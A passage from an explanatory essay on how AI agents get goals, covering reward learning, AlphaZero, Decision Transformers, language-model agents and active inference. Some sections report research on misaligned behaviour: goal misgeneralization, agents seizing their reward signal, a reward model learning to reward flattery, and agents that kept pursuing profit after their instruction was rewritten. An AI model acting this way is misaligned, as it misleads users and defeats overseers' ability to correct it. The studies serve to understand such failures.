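The main difficulty is delay. In the corridor, the reward comes only on entering cell 5, so a learner has to work out how much credit the earlier step from cell 3 to cell 4 deserves. *Temporal-difference learning*, which Sutton described in 1988, does this by comparing each estimate of value with the one that follows it. After every step, the learner calculates an error,

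δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is its estimate for the situation it has just left, r is the reward it received, V(s′) is its estimate for the situation it has reached, and γ is the discount.

Suppose the learner gives cell 3 a value of 0.5 and cell 4 a value of 1, with a discount of 0.9. It steps from cell 3 to cell 4 and receives no reward. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, so cell 3 was better than the learner had estimated. The learner then raises its estimate by a fraction of the error, set by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value of cell 3 becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.54. The next time the learner takes this step, the error is 0.36 and the value rises to 0.576. Each visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the error shrinks towards zero as the estimate approaches 0.9, the value of going right that we calculated earlier.

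These value estimates are a *critic*, as in LeCun's design, and the policy is the *actor*. In *actor-critic* learning, the same error trains both. Suppose the actor steps right from cell 3 half the time. The step it just took to the right gave an error of 0.4, so the training rule makes that step more likely. In one common version of the rule, with a learning rate of 0.1, its probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.51. If the actor had gone left to cell 2, and the critic valued that cell at 0.3, the error would have been 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.23, and the rule would have made that step less likely. After thousands of these small corrections, the agent walks right. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, describes reward prediction errors in the activity of dopamine neurons, so brains may use a similar mechanism.

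A critic can therefore train the actor on steps that bring no reward. Silver and colleagues rely on this when they consider whether reward provides too little information to learn from. They add that an agent may also learn to predict its observations, or learn by watching others, whenever that helps it collect more reward later. Their position is closer to LeCun's than their title suggests, because they don't object to world models, though they think a model is justified by how it helps the agent collect reward.

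### Go without human games

The best historical evidence for the view comes from board games. MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) recounts that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned by studying games people had played. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and received a reward only at the end of each game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

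AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore promising continuations. Because the search looks ahead, the move it selects is usually better than the one the network alone would select. Training then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choice and its forecast closer to the actual result. The two outputs correspond to actor and critic, although the forecast is trained on the final result rather than on a temporal-difference error at each step.

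*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), DeepMind's paper on the program, reports that it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, the Japanese form of chess. DeepMind's 2018 paper on AlphaZero gives these results:

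| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws |
| Shogi | Elmo | Won 91.2 per cent of games |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61 per cent of games |

Earlier researchers treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems, each with its own methods, and found the results very hard to combine. AlphaZero learned all of these skills together from a single reward, and it found opening sequences that were new to human players. The reward-is-enough hypothesis predicts this pattern.

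AlphaZero, however, could plan and predict before it learned anything from reward, because its programmers supplied the search procedure and the rules of the game gave it a perfect world model. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, is better evidence that learning from reward can produce prediction, because it had to learn its own model of each game. It trained that model to predict rewards, values and moves, and it matched AlphaZero's strength, though its programmers still supplied the search procedure.

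A game with known rules also suits learning unusually well. A computer can simulate it exactly, as many times as needed, whereas a person playing eight games a day would need almost 1,700 years to play 4.9 million. Games end fairly soon, and the rules settle who has won. A program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. The kitchen robot has none of these advantages. It has to wash up in real time, and in the 2021 paper a person has to inspect the kitchen now and then to decide whether it is clean.

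### From games to experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, largely accept this limitation. They write that the game-playing agents did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended reality. Training on human data produced systems with a much wider range of abilities, but in their view it also limited what those systems could achieve. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and it would have needed to test its ideas against the world to improve on that explanation.

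They want agents that learn throughout long lives and receive *grounded* rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. For example, a reward is grounded if somebody eats a cake and says whether it was tasty, even though the reward comes from a person. An expert's score for the recipe alone is a prejudgement, and an agent that learns from it can't discover a good cake that the expert would dismiss.

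One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a system that checks proofs. That is an impressive ratio, but the program had human work to start from, and a proof checker gives verdicts as clear as those of a board game. (Reward training of language models raises a further question, whether it creates abilities or selects among those they already have.)

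Silver and Sutton have both since founded companies to pursue the idea. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he wants to build a learner that discovers "the foundations of all knowledge" for itself. In an interview reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel and self-taught systems to a renewable one. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, puts the company's value at $5 billion and says it plans to use the methods behind the game-playing systems. The valuation reflects investors' confidence, but it does not show whether the methods will work outside games.

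Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls having a goal a central part of the mind and says language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued that generative AI imitates well but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. Because this argument is about imitation, it is much weaker against a language model that also learns from rewards.

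His own design has many parts. *The Oak Architecture*, NeurIPS's summary of a talk on the design, lists five steps by which an agent creates new abstractions. The agent constructs a feature, sets itself the subtask of achieving it, learns an *option* (a way of behaving that achieves the subtask), learns a model of where the option leads, and plans with that model. A kitchen robot might pick out "sink empty" as a feature, learn to empty the sink, learn how long this takes, and then treat it as a single action in a larger plan. Reward remains the final standard, but the designer has specified how to form concepts, models and plans. The design is consistent with the 2021 paper, which leaves open how to build a good reward-maximiser, but it suggests that the designer has to build a good deal.

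### What a single number can express

Critics of the reward hypothesis doubt that one number can represent every goal. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a journal response to the 2021 paper, and *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022) both raise this objection. The alternative is a *vector* reward, which gives each objective its own number.

Suppose the kitchen robot's day can go in three ways. It can score 10 for cleanliness and 0 for the children's safety, or 0 and 10, or 4 and 4. The family wants the third. If the reward is a weighted average with weight w on cleanliness, the three days are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of 10w and 10(1 − w) is always 5 or more, so no weight makes the robot choose the balanced day.

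A defender of this view can reply that the reward doesn't have to be an average. Using the lower of the day's two scores gives 0, 0 and 4, which is the right order. But this reward has to be calculated from the whole day's totals. If the robot cleans all morning and watches the children all afternoon, the lower score is zero at every moment, although neither total for the day is zero.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. A *Markov* reward depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose the agent in the corridor has to walk it twice and leave by the same end both times, with either end acceptable. Let the reward be x for leaving by the left and y for leaving by the right. The two acceptable courses then give total rewards of 2x and 2y, while leaving by different ends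 gives x + y, which is halfway between them. Since x + y can't be lower than both, no choice of x and y makes both acceptable courses better than the unacceptable ones.

Memory solves this problem, because if the description of the situation includes which end the agent used the first time, the reward can be 1 for a match. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup contributed to both this work and *Reward is enough*, where what the environment sends back to the agent may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, specify exactly what a goal must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. Among other things, it must give a consistent ranking of any two prospects. Somebody who can't say whether a career is worth more or less than a friendship does not meet that condition. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas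 of Reinforcement Learning*, list the hypothesis as one of the dogmas that have shaped their field.

These results are less of a problem for the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which requires only one suitable goal. Collecting pebbles is easy to express as a reward, and if learning to do it produced all the abilities of intelligence, it would not matter that some other goal can't be expressed that way.

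In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes raises a problem that does affect learning. He imagines designing the brain of a bird that has to learn its song and also decide whether to practise or look for food. If better singing earns more reward, a poor singer gets the least reward for practising, even though it needs the practice most. He proposes giving different rewards to different parts of the brain. Silver and his coauthors could answer that the bird's long-run success still favours practice, and they do allow an agent's internal reward to differ from the goal it was designed for. But evolution or an engineer then has to supply those internal rewards as well.

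### Data and time

Even if reward is enough in principle, learning from it may take far too long. For example, a lock might have twenty switches, each with two positions, and give a reward of 1 when all of them are right and 0 otherwise. A learner trying settings at random has about one chance in a million of opening it on each attempt, or about one in a billion if there are thirty switches. Until the lock opens, every reward is zero, and if the learner's value estimates also start at zero, so is every temporal-difference error. The learner could make hundreds of thousands of attempts without learning anything.

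Silver and colleagues say that they can't guarantee how much experience an agent needs, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They reply that natural environments offer more help than the lock does. A learner can watch somebody else open it, or use what it knows about other locks. Designers can also add rewards for curiosity. These answers are reasonable, but they make much of the learning depend on the learner's other equipment rather than on the reward.

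Some of these abilities have to be present at birth. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions, and the 2021 paper accepts that such knowledge can't come from the animal's own experience. In nature it comes from evolution, which the paper treats as a second process of maximisation, with reproductive success as the reward. So the hypothesis covers the gazelle only if we count its ancestors' experience too. An engineer starting from nothing would have to reproduce some of that evolutionary history or find a substitute for it.

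### Who writes the reward

The pebble example also shows why someone still has to choose the reward carefully. If almost any reward leads to intelligence, then a badly chosen one does too, and an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would become highly capable and cover the coast in quarries.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an agent pursuing one fixed reward doesn't look like a general-purpose assistant. They propose using a neural network as the reward function. For example, when a user says "improve my fitness", the network returns some combination of heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user reports from time to time how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the combination accordingly. Learning therefore happens at two levels, as the agent learns to improve the measurements and the network learns which measurements lead to the user's satisfaction. They suggest that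 people could correct a mistaken reward this way before it did serious harm, though they acknowledge that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed and that agents acting alone over long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

The adjustment could also make things worse. In a fitness assistant, praising users might raise their reported satisfaction faster than exercise does, and a reward network trained on those reports could then learn to reward praise. The designers also still choose one standard in advance, the user's satisfaction. This standard resembles the separate source of motivation in the last section, except that it comes from a person outside the machine.

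### Reward as distinct from goal

So far we have assumed that an agent trained on a reward ends up wanting that reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that training uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to it, and that the resulting agent need not care about reward at all. For example, if an agent has never seized control of its own reward signal, training has never reinforced that behaviour.

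The actor-critic rule shows what he means. The reward enters the formula for the error, and the error changes the probabilities of the actor's steps. After training, the actor can walk right from every cell with the reward switched off. It contains nothing that represents reward, and a simple enough actor doesn't represent cell 5 either. Such an actor has learned a habit from reward, but it therefore has no goal in the sense used here, which is a represented outcome that guides action.

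When researchers say that agents maximise reward, they often mean only that a designer writes the reward and the algorithm looks for a policy that collects a lot of it. Turner's point is compatible with that. It applies less well to designs such as MuZero, which predicts future rewards and chooses moves partly using those predictions, so a representation of reward does guide its actions.

The goal an agent has learned may become apparent only when conditions change. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

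## The view that prediction needs no separate motive

Silver and Sutton expect an agent to learn to predict because prediction helps it collect reward. Other researchers start with prediction and expect purposeful action to follow from it. They have developed two theories, both of which describe an agent as a kind of predictor. The first comes from machine learning and concerns systems that learn to predict what people or other agents do. Such a system acts as soon as something carries out its predictions. The second is *active inference*, Friston's theory that an organism predicts its own sensations and acts to make the predictions come true.

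The essay *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* matches several terms between the two vocabularies. But the systems differ greatly, because a model that learns from recorded text can't change the text, whereas an organism's actions change what it senses next. Neither kind of predictor can choose its actions by accuracy alone, for the reason given in the corridor example.

### Asking a predictor for a result

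The predictor that learned from a thousand people in the corridor could only repeat the mixture of behaviour in its recordings. A researcher can get more out of the same recordings by labelling each with its result and asking what people did when the result was good. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a network this way in *Decision Transformer*, using the architecture behind language models. Each step of a recording consists of the reward still to come (the *return*), the situation and the action, and the network learns to predict the action. A user enters the return they want, and the network predicts an action that would go with that return. A program carries out the action and lowers the target return by any reward received, and the network predicts again. The network has no value estimates and makes no temporal-difference corrections.

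Suppose the predictor's recordings of the corridor show somebody who starts in cell 3 and steps left or right at random until they reach an end, with a reward of 1 in cell 5. We score each run with the earlier discount of 0.9, although Chen and colleagues don't use a discount.

| Return requested | Recorded runs that match | Chance of stepping right from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Right, right | 1 |
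| 0.729 | Right, left, right, right; or left, right, right, right | 1/2 |
| 0 | Every run that ends in cell 1 | 1/4 |

Nobody in the recordings was trying to reach a particular cell, but the predictor goes straight to cell 5 when someone asks it for a return of 0.9. Chen and colleagues showed the same effect by training a network on random walks through a small graph and then having it generate shortest paths.

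They also compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning from recorded data. For each of four Atari video games, the network was trained on 500,000 recorded steps, 1 per cent of those available. It was competitive with a leading temporal-difference method in three games, but in Qbert it scored 15 to the other method's 104, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. It did much better than plain imitation when the recordings mixed good runs with bad. On one such set of recordings, from a simulated hopping robot, it scored 83 and imitation scored 28.

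The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies difficulty with *trajectory stitching*, or combining parts of different recordings, as the central limitation of the approach. If one recording shows the way from a house to a bridge and another shows the way from the bridge to a shop, the predictor may never have seen a successful trip from the house to the shop. A learner with value estimates can join the two halves because it passes the value of reaching the bridge back to earlier steps in the first recording. Researchers have since built variants that stitch better. Other variants, reviewed in *DT-JEPA* (2026), replace the requested return with a demonstration of the task or a future situation to reach.

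The network has no preference for 0.9 over 0 and will produce failure just as readily if somebody requests it. The predictor therefore needs no motivational part, but somebody outside it has to supply the request.

### Predictors that imitate agents

A language model estimates the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. Its training data contain only what people wrote, with no direct record of what they believed or wanted. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can still learn about the writers' aims, because knowing something about a writer helps to predict the next word.

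Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and contains ten propositions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labelling them by author. The articles it then generated fell into the three types in nearly equal numbers. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98 per cent of the time from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type, it generated that type's propositions 89 per cent of the time.

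The encyclopedia's authors have beliefs but no aims. Andreas finds a modest aim in a 2017 experiment, in which researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was praising the product or complaining about it, and it predicted the tone of film reviews with 92 per cent accuracy. Setting the unit's value high or low made the network write praise or complaints. Andreas describes people as forming intentions from their beliefs and desires, then acting on those intentions. He claims that language models sometimes infer rough versions of all three and use them to predict text. He doesn't conclude that the model itself is an agent. The network trained on the encyclopedia contradicts itself from one article to the next, but it can act like any one of the encyclopedia's authors.

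The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, takes the same idea further for models such as GPT-3. It compares the model to a law of physics, which governs people and rocks alike, whatever the people want. A model continuing a story can produce the plans of both a smuggler and the customs officer pursuing him, and both characters vanish when the scene ends. janus calls the model a *simulator* and the characters *simulacra*. In this account, the trained system is distinct from the agent we see acting, whereas theorists who wrote about reinforcement learning had tended to assume they were the same.

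*Simulators* argues that a predictor's skill doesn't limit the goals of the agents it can imitate, or how stupid they can be, and calls this the *prediction orthogonality thesis*. For example, a model that is excellent at predicting bad chess players will play bad chess. *Janus Simulators*, an Astral Codex Ten article about the essay, retells the case of a user who got a dumb answer from a model, then got a smart one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer. The first time, the model had been continuing a text in which a dumb answer was likely.

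The essay describes models trained only to predict. Companies now also train their assistants with rewards, which may make one character much more persistent than the others. The picture of a model as a law without preferences therefore probably fits these assistants less well.

### A language model in a loop

A predicted action does nothing until something carries it out, and in today's agents an ordinary program does this. The program gives the model a text containing the task, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model continues the text, and its continuation may include a command, such as a web search or a change to a file. The program runs the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. *Push Your Agent* (2026) notes that such agents now routinely collect evidence,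 edit code and operate websites.

The goal is written in the text, which the model rereads at every step along with everything that has happened since. Experimenters can measure whether the agent sticks to that goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, in grids with walls and told it to reach a goal square. Its moves were less accurate in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting the grid, or exchanging the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The agent from the last section that ran past its coin to the right-hand end would have failed this test badly.

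The model also fetched a key every time a locked door stood in the way. When the door was removed, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Keys usually matter in stories and games, so a predictor could well learn to go for them, but the experiment doesn't establish that this was the reason. Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the agent's position and the goal from the model's internal activity, and the agent's moves broadly agreed with the map. This is some evidence that the agent represents its goal, though the agreement alone can't prove that the map guides its moves.

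Longer tasks are harder. *Push Your Agent* asks agents to collect a set number of valid items and finds that leading systems often collect 50 but do much worse at 100. In one set of tests, an external program that tracked progress raised the success rate to between 69 and 78 per cent and stopped the agents from submitting duplicates, so the program did some of the work of keeping to the goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovers. Running out of room for the record of the run doesn't seem to be the cause.

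*Goal drift* occurs when an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal in its instructions. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes it to a temporary subgoal replacing the original goal. For example, an agent assigned to check answers might keep insisting on certainty, so that its team never finishes. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) found some drift in every agent they tested. They linked it to the models' growing tendency to continue earlier patterns as the record gets longer.

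*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeats their stock-trading simulation with newer models, mostly from 2025. The agent has to maximise profit while under pressure from news and messages to reduce emissions instead. If it has invested its whole budget, its drift score is the share of the money in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted and the newer models hardly did. But when newer models continued from a record in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several kept drifting. Across the stock-trading experiments, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

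In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the experimenters rewrote the original instruction to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons before answering switched to low emissions, as did the GPT and Gemini models. Menon and colleagues leave the cause of the failures open. I think the first two models failed because their record now appeared to show an agent that had disobeyed its instruction 15 times, and a good predictor would expect such an agent to disobey again.

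This kind of inconsistency differs from steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by running a model many times on the same task. If an agent sent to cell 5 always ends in cell 1, its error is systematic. If it ends in either cell unpredictably, much of its error is variance, which they call incoherence. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less so in others, so the researchers doubt that size alone will eliminate incoherence. These results show that the goals of a predictor in a loop depend on the whole record, of which the instruction is only one part, but they do not show that the predictor lacks goals.

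### The predictor that believes its own choices

A more basic objection to using a predictor of behaviour as an agent is that the predictor can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the world, as Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations*.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. A demonstrator always knows where it is and opens that box. The predictor learns from recordings that show which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside, but not what the demonstrator knew. As a spectator, it correctly gives each box a probability of ½ before the demonstrator moves, and correctly concludes that the prize is in A once the demonstrator opens A.

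Now the predictor has to choose. It still gives each box ½, so it picks one at random, say A. It then updates as it did when it was watching:

P(prize in A | A chosen) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The 1 is the chance that a demonstrator would open A if the prize were in A, and the 0 is the chance that they would open A if it were in B. The predictor now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize in A, but it is wrong half the time. If it had picked B, it would have assigned probability 1 to finding the prize there.

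In the recordings, the location of the prize caused the choice, which made the choice good evidence of the location. The predictor's own choice came from a random draw and is evidence of nothing. The remedy is to treat it as an *intervention*, written do(A), which cuts the link from the location to the choice. The chance of choosing A is then ½ wherever the prize is, and

P(prize in A | do(A)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

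The predictor remains unsure until it opens the box, and what it finds there is evidence. It can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

To apply the remedy, the system has to know what causes what. If a host waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in the chosen box, choosing A does determine where the prize is. The recordings would look the same in both games.

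Errors of this kind can build up. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The system imitates an expert who plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If the imitator plays machine 3 and loses, the odds that machine 3 is the best one, rather than any given rival, should fall to a third of what they were, because the best machine loses a quarter of the time and the others three-quarters. But if the imitator treats its own play as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six, so a losing play doubles them. In one of their simulations, the imitator settled on a bad machine, played it 19 times out of 20 and won five times. When it treated its plays as interventions, it tried several machines and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three published runs.

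Asking for a good result doesn't solve the problem, because the request can also act as false evidence. Suppose a player can take 1 for certain or open a box that contains 10 one time in a hundred and is otherwise empty. In recordings of random players, everybody who got 10 had opened the box. A predictor asked for 10 will therefore open the box every time, as if the request were evidence that the prize is there, and will average 0.1 instead of the certain 1.

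The delusion does little harm when the system can see what the demonstrator saw. If the boxes are transparent, the predictor doesn't have to guess. A clearly stated task helps a language model in the same way, but when the text is ambiguous, the model's own earlier sentences can mislead it. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that it has tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when the customer next asks. The inherited drift in the trading simulation may be a milder case, in which the model treats earlier actions in the record as evidence of the agent's goal.

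A system can learn the distinction in training if an expert is available. The system predicts the expert's action and takes one of its own, and the expert then shows what they would have done. Training corrects the prediction without penalising the action the system took. Recordings can't provide this correction, because they no longer apply once the system acts differently, and another recording that begins with the same action may come from a game with the prize elsewhere. Adding more recordings doesn't help, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem. Reinforcement learning avoids the mistake because it treats an action as something the agent chooses, with no hidden cause to infer.

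### Active inference

In active inference, an agent predicts its own sensations. The *surprise* of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model assigns to it. Using base 2, an observation with a probability of ½ has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/32 has a surprise of 5 bits. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate exactly, so the theory uses *variational free energy*, which is never lower than the surprise and is easier to calculate.

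An agent can reduce the mismatch between what it expects and what it senses in two ways. Someone who expects to be warm but feels a draught can conclude that a window is open, which changes their beliefs to fit the sensation, or they can shut the window, which changes the sensation to fit their expectation. In Friston's theory, perception and action therefore serve the same purpose.

Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, shows that the perceptual half is familiar. If nothing restricts the form of the agent's beliefs, minimising free energy gives the same answer as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. What the theory has to offer about motivation lies in how it handles actions whose results are still to come. For these, it uses the *expected free energy*, which a course of action should make as low as possible:

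G = average of −log p̃(o) − expected information gain.

Here o is a future observation, and p̃ is a probability distribution that gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. The first term is therefore low when the agent expects those observations, and the second rewards it for learning about the hidden state of the world. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, explain that the agent assumes it achieved its goals and infers what it probably did. Users ask a Decision Transformer to do something similar.

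*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, 2026) works through an example with a maze. Cheese is equally likely to be in the left or right arm, and there is a shock in the other. The agent can enter an arm, where it is then stuck, or first visit a cue that indicates where the cheese is. It plans only one step ahead. To illustrate the two terms, suppose the agent's preferences assign 1 bit of surprise to cheese, 3 bits to either reading of the cue and 5 bits to a shock.

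| First move | Average surprise | Information gained | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an arm | (1 + 5) / 2 = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Visit the cue | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The model treats what the agent finds in an arm as a coin toss, so there is nothing to learn from it. On preferences alone, the agent would rate the cue and the arms equally. The cue also offers one bit of information, so the agent goes there first, learns where the cheese is and goes to get it.

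The curiosity in this example doesn't follow from minimising surprise. Millidge and colleagues derive what they consider the natural extension of free energy to future events and find that it discourages exploration. Expected free energy differs from this extension only by the information term, so the theory's founders had in effect added a drive to learn. An agent that only maximises reward would also visit the cue if it could plan two steps ahead, because that is the way to get the cheese. Gershman points out that, more generally, information is valuable as a means to reward in any problem of this sort, without a special term for it.

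### The dark room

If organisms try to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected happens in it. Critics have raised this *dark room problem* for years. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith recently raised it again, arguing that because such a life has little appeal, perception and action must serve some purpose beyond avoiding surprise.

The standard reply is that surprise is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes sensations that vary little from sensations that are probable for a given kind of creature. Suppose a person's model gives a probability of ½ to an hour with food and company, and 1/1024 to an hour in the dark without either. Each dark hour then has a surprise of 10 bits, even if the darkness never changes, so the person leaves. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment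 systems* adds that a bat might be content to stay in the dark. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a discussion of the textbook of that name, answers Godfrey-Smith in much the same way.

Some defenders say instead that agents leave a dark room because they are optimistic about what they will find outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* rejects this, since the same "optimism" would lead a creature that belongs in the dark to go there, and seeking out a dull place is hardly optimistic. Where a creature goes depends on which states are characteristic of it according to its model.

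This answers the objection as stated, provided that the expectation of food and company works as an aim rather than a forecast, to use Byrnes's distinction. A month in the dark would correct a forecast. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, natural selection can supply such expectations, for example the aversion to low blood sugar and dehydration. Byrnes would assign these to his Steering Subsystem.

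### Whether the motive has gone

A theory has removed motivation if nothing in the agent could change what it pursues without changing its knowledge of the world. In the maze, we can swap the preferences for cheese and shock, assigning 1 bit to shock and 5 to cheese. The agent's knowledge of the maze stays the same. It still visits the cue first, for the same reason as before, but then goes to the shock. The preferences therefore play the same role as the reward did in the corridor.

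This example also shows how such an agent can be translated into a reward-driven one. If the agent prefers cheese to shock by 4 bits, its preferred distribution makes cheese 16 times as probable as shock. Raising 2 to the power of each utility and dividing each result by the total turns any finite list of utilities into probabilities. Gershman therefore calls this form of planning a "notational variant" of standard decision theory, as long as probabilities and utilities match. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) also associates the preference term with reward and utility. In *Scaling active inference* (2019), which applies the method to reinforcement learning tasks, the agent's preferences are about the reward signal, and the preference term improves as the predicted reward rises.

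Wilson and colleagues write that active inference keeps beliefs and desires distinct, with beliefs in the agent's estimate of the current state and desires in its prior preferences over observations. It expresses both as probabilities, so the agent can weigh gaining information against getting what it prefers on a single scale. This is an advantage for designers, and brains may work this way. But expressing desires as probabilities doesn't explain where they come from.

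According to Gershman, the theory could make distinctive predictions where probability and utility differ, or if brains use its particular approximations. He gives the example of somebody born into poverty, for whom deprivation is both very probable and very bad. Defenders usually stipulate that probability and utility coincide, assuming that evolution made us assign low probability to states in which our ancestors failed to reproduce. A stricter version that took an agent's preferences entirely from its own experience would need no separate motive, but it would predict that, other things being equal, people who grow up poor will work to stay poor.

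## The view that an agent must choose its own goals

The agents described so far are given their goals. A designer puts the reward in cell 5, a user asks a Decision Transformer for a return of 0.9, and evolution or an engineer sets the preferences of an active inference agent. Some psychologists and roboticists think this leaves out a large part of agency, because people also have to decide what to pursue. A child at play, for example, chooses goals without anybody setting a task. On this view, a system that is good at pursuing the goals it receives must also be able to choose goals to be a general agent.

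### Selecting a goal and sticking to it

*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) divides mental life into two phases. During *goal selection*, a person weighs the benefits and drawbacks of what they could do next. Once they are *goal engaged*, they value things mainly by how much they advance the chosen goal. A goal here is a representation that links an outcome the person cares about, perceptions that show how close it is, and a plan for getting there. This makes a goal more specific than a drive. Hunger, for example, makes a person more likely to choose to eat, but someone with a deadline can ignore it.

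The same activity can have a very different value in the two phases. A traveller may doubt that a game of solitaire is worth starting, but then play for hours. O'Reilly and colleagues think this happens because each card placed is a small step forward, and such steps trigger bursts of dopamine. Meanwhile, the traveller forms a more balanced estimate of the game's value, which affects the next choice. The researchers explain procrastination the same way. Someone may write a paper quite contentedly once they have begun, but when the next paper comes up they remember the effort and choose something else. The researchers also suggest that depression may largely be a failure to select goals, since even a strongly depressed person can become absorbed in an activity and then be unable to settle on another.

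An agent has good reasons to stick with a goal once it has chosen one. If it reconsidered everything at each step, it might waver between two goals and reach neither. A fixed goal also lets it reason backward, which Yudkowsky recommended for long plans and which O'Reilly and colleagues consider more tractable than projecting every possible action forward. But an agent engaged in pursuing a goal may miss a better option. If progress stops for long enough, frustration makes people look for another plan, and only later for another goal.

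O'Reilly and colleagues start from observations in the first author's daily life, such as children becoming agitated when they have nothing particular to do, and they call this evidence anecdotal. They also built a computational model of the brain areas involved and ran it on a simple foraging task. The model shows that the mechanism can work, but not that brains use it.

*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes an experiment that gives the idea firmer support. Participants had to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as fast as possible. After they planned a route, an apparently random disruption moved some of them closer to the other target. Switching would have been quicker, but they typically kept to their original target.

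### What a goal changes

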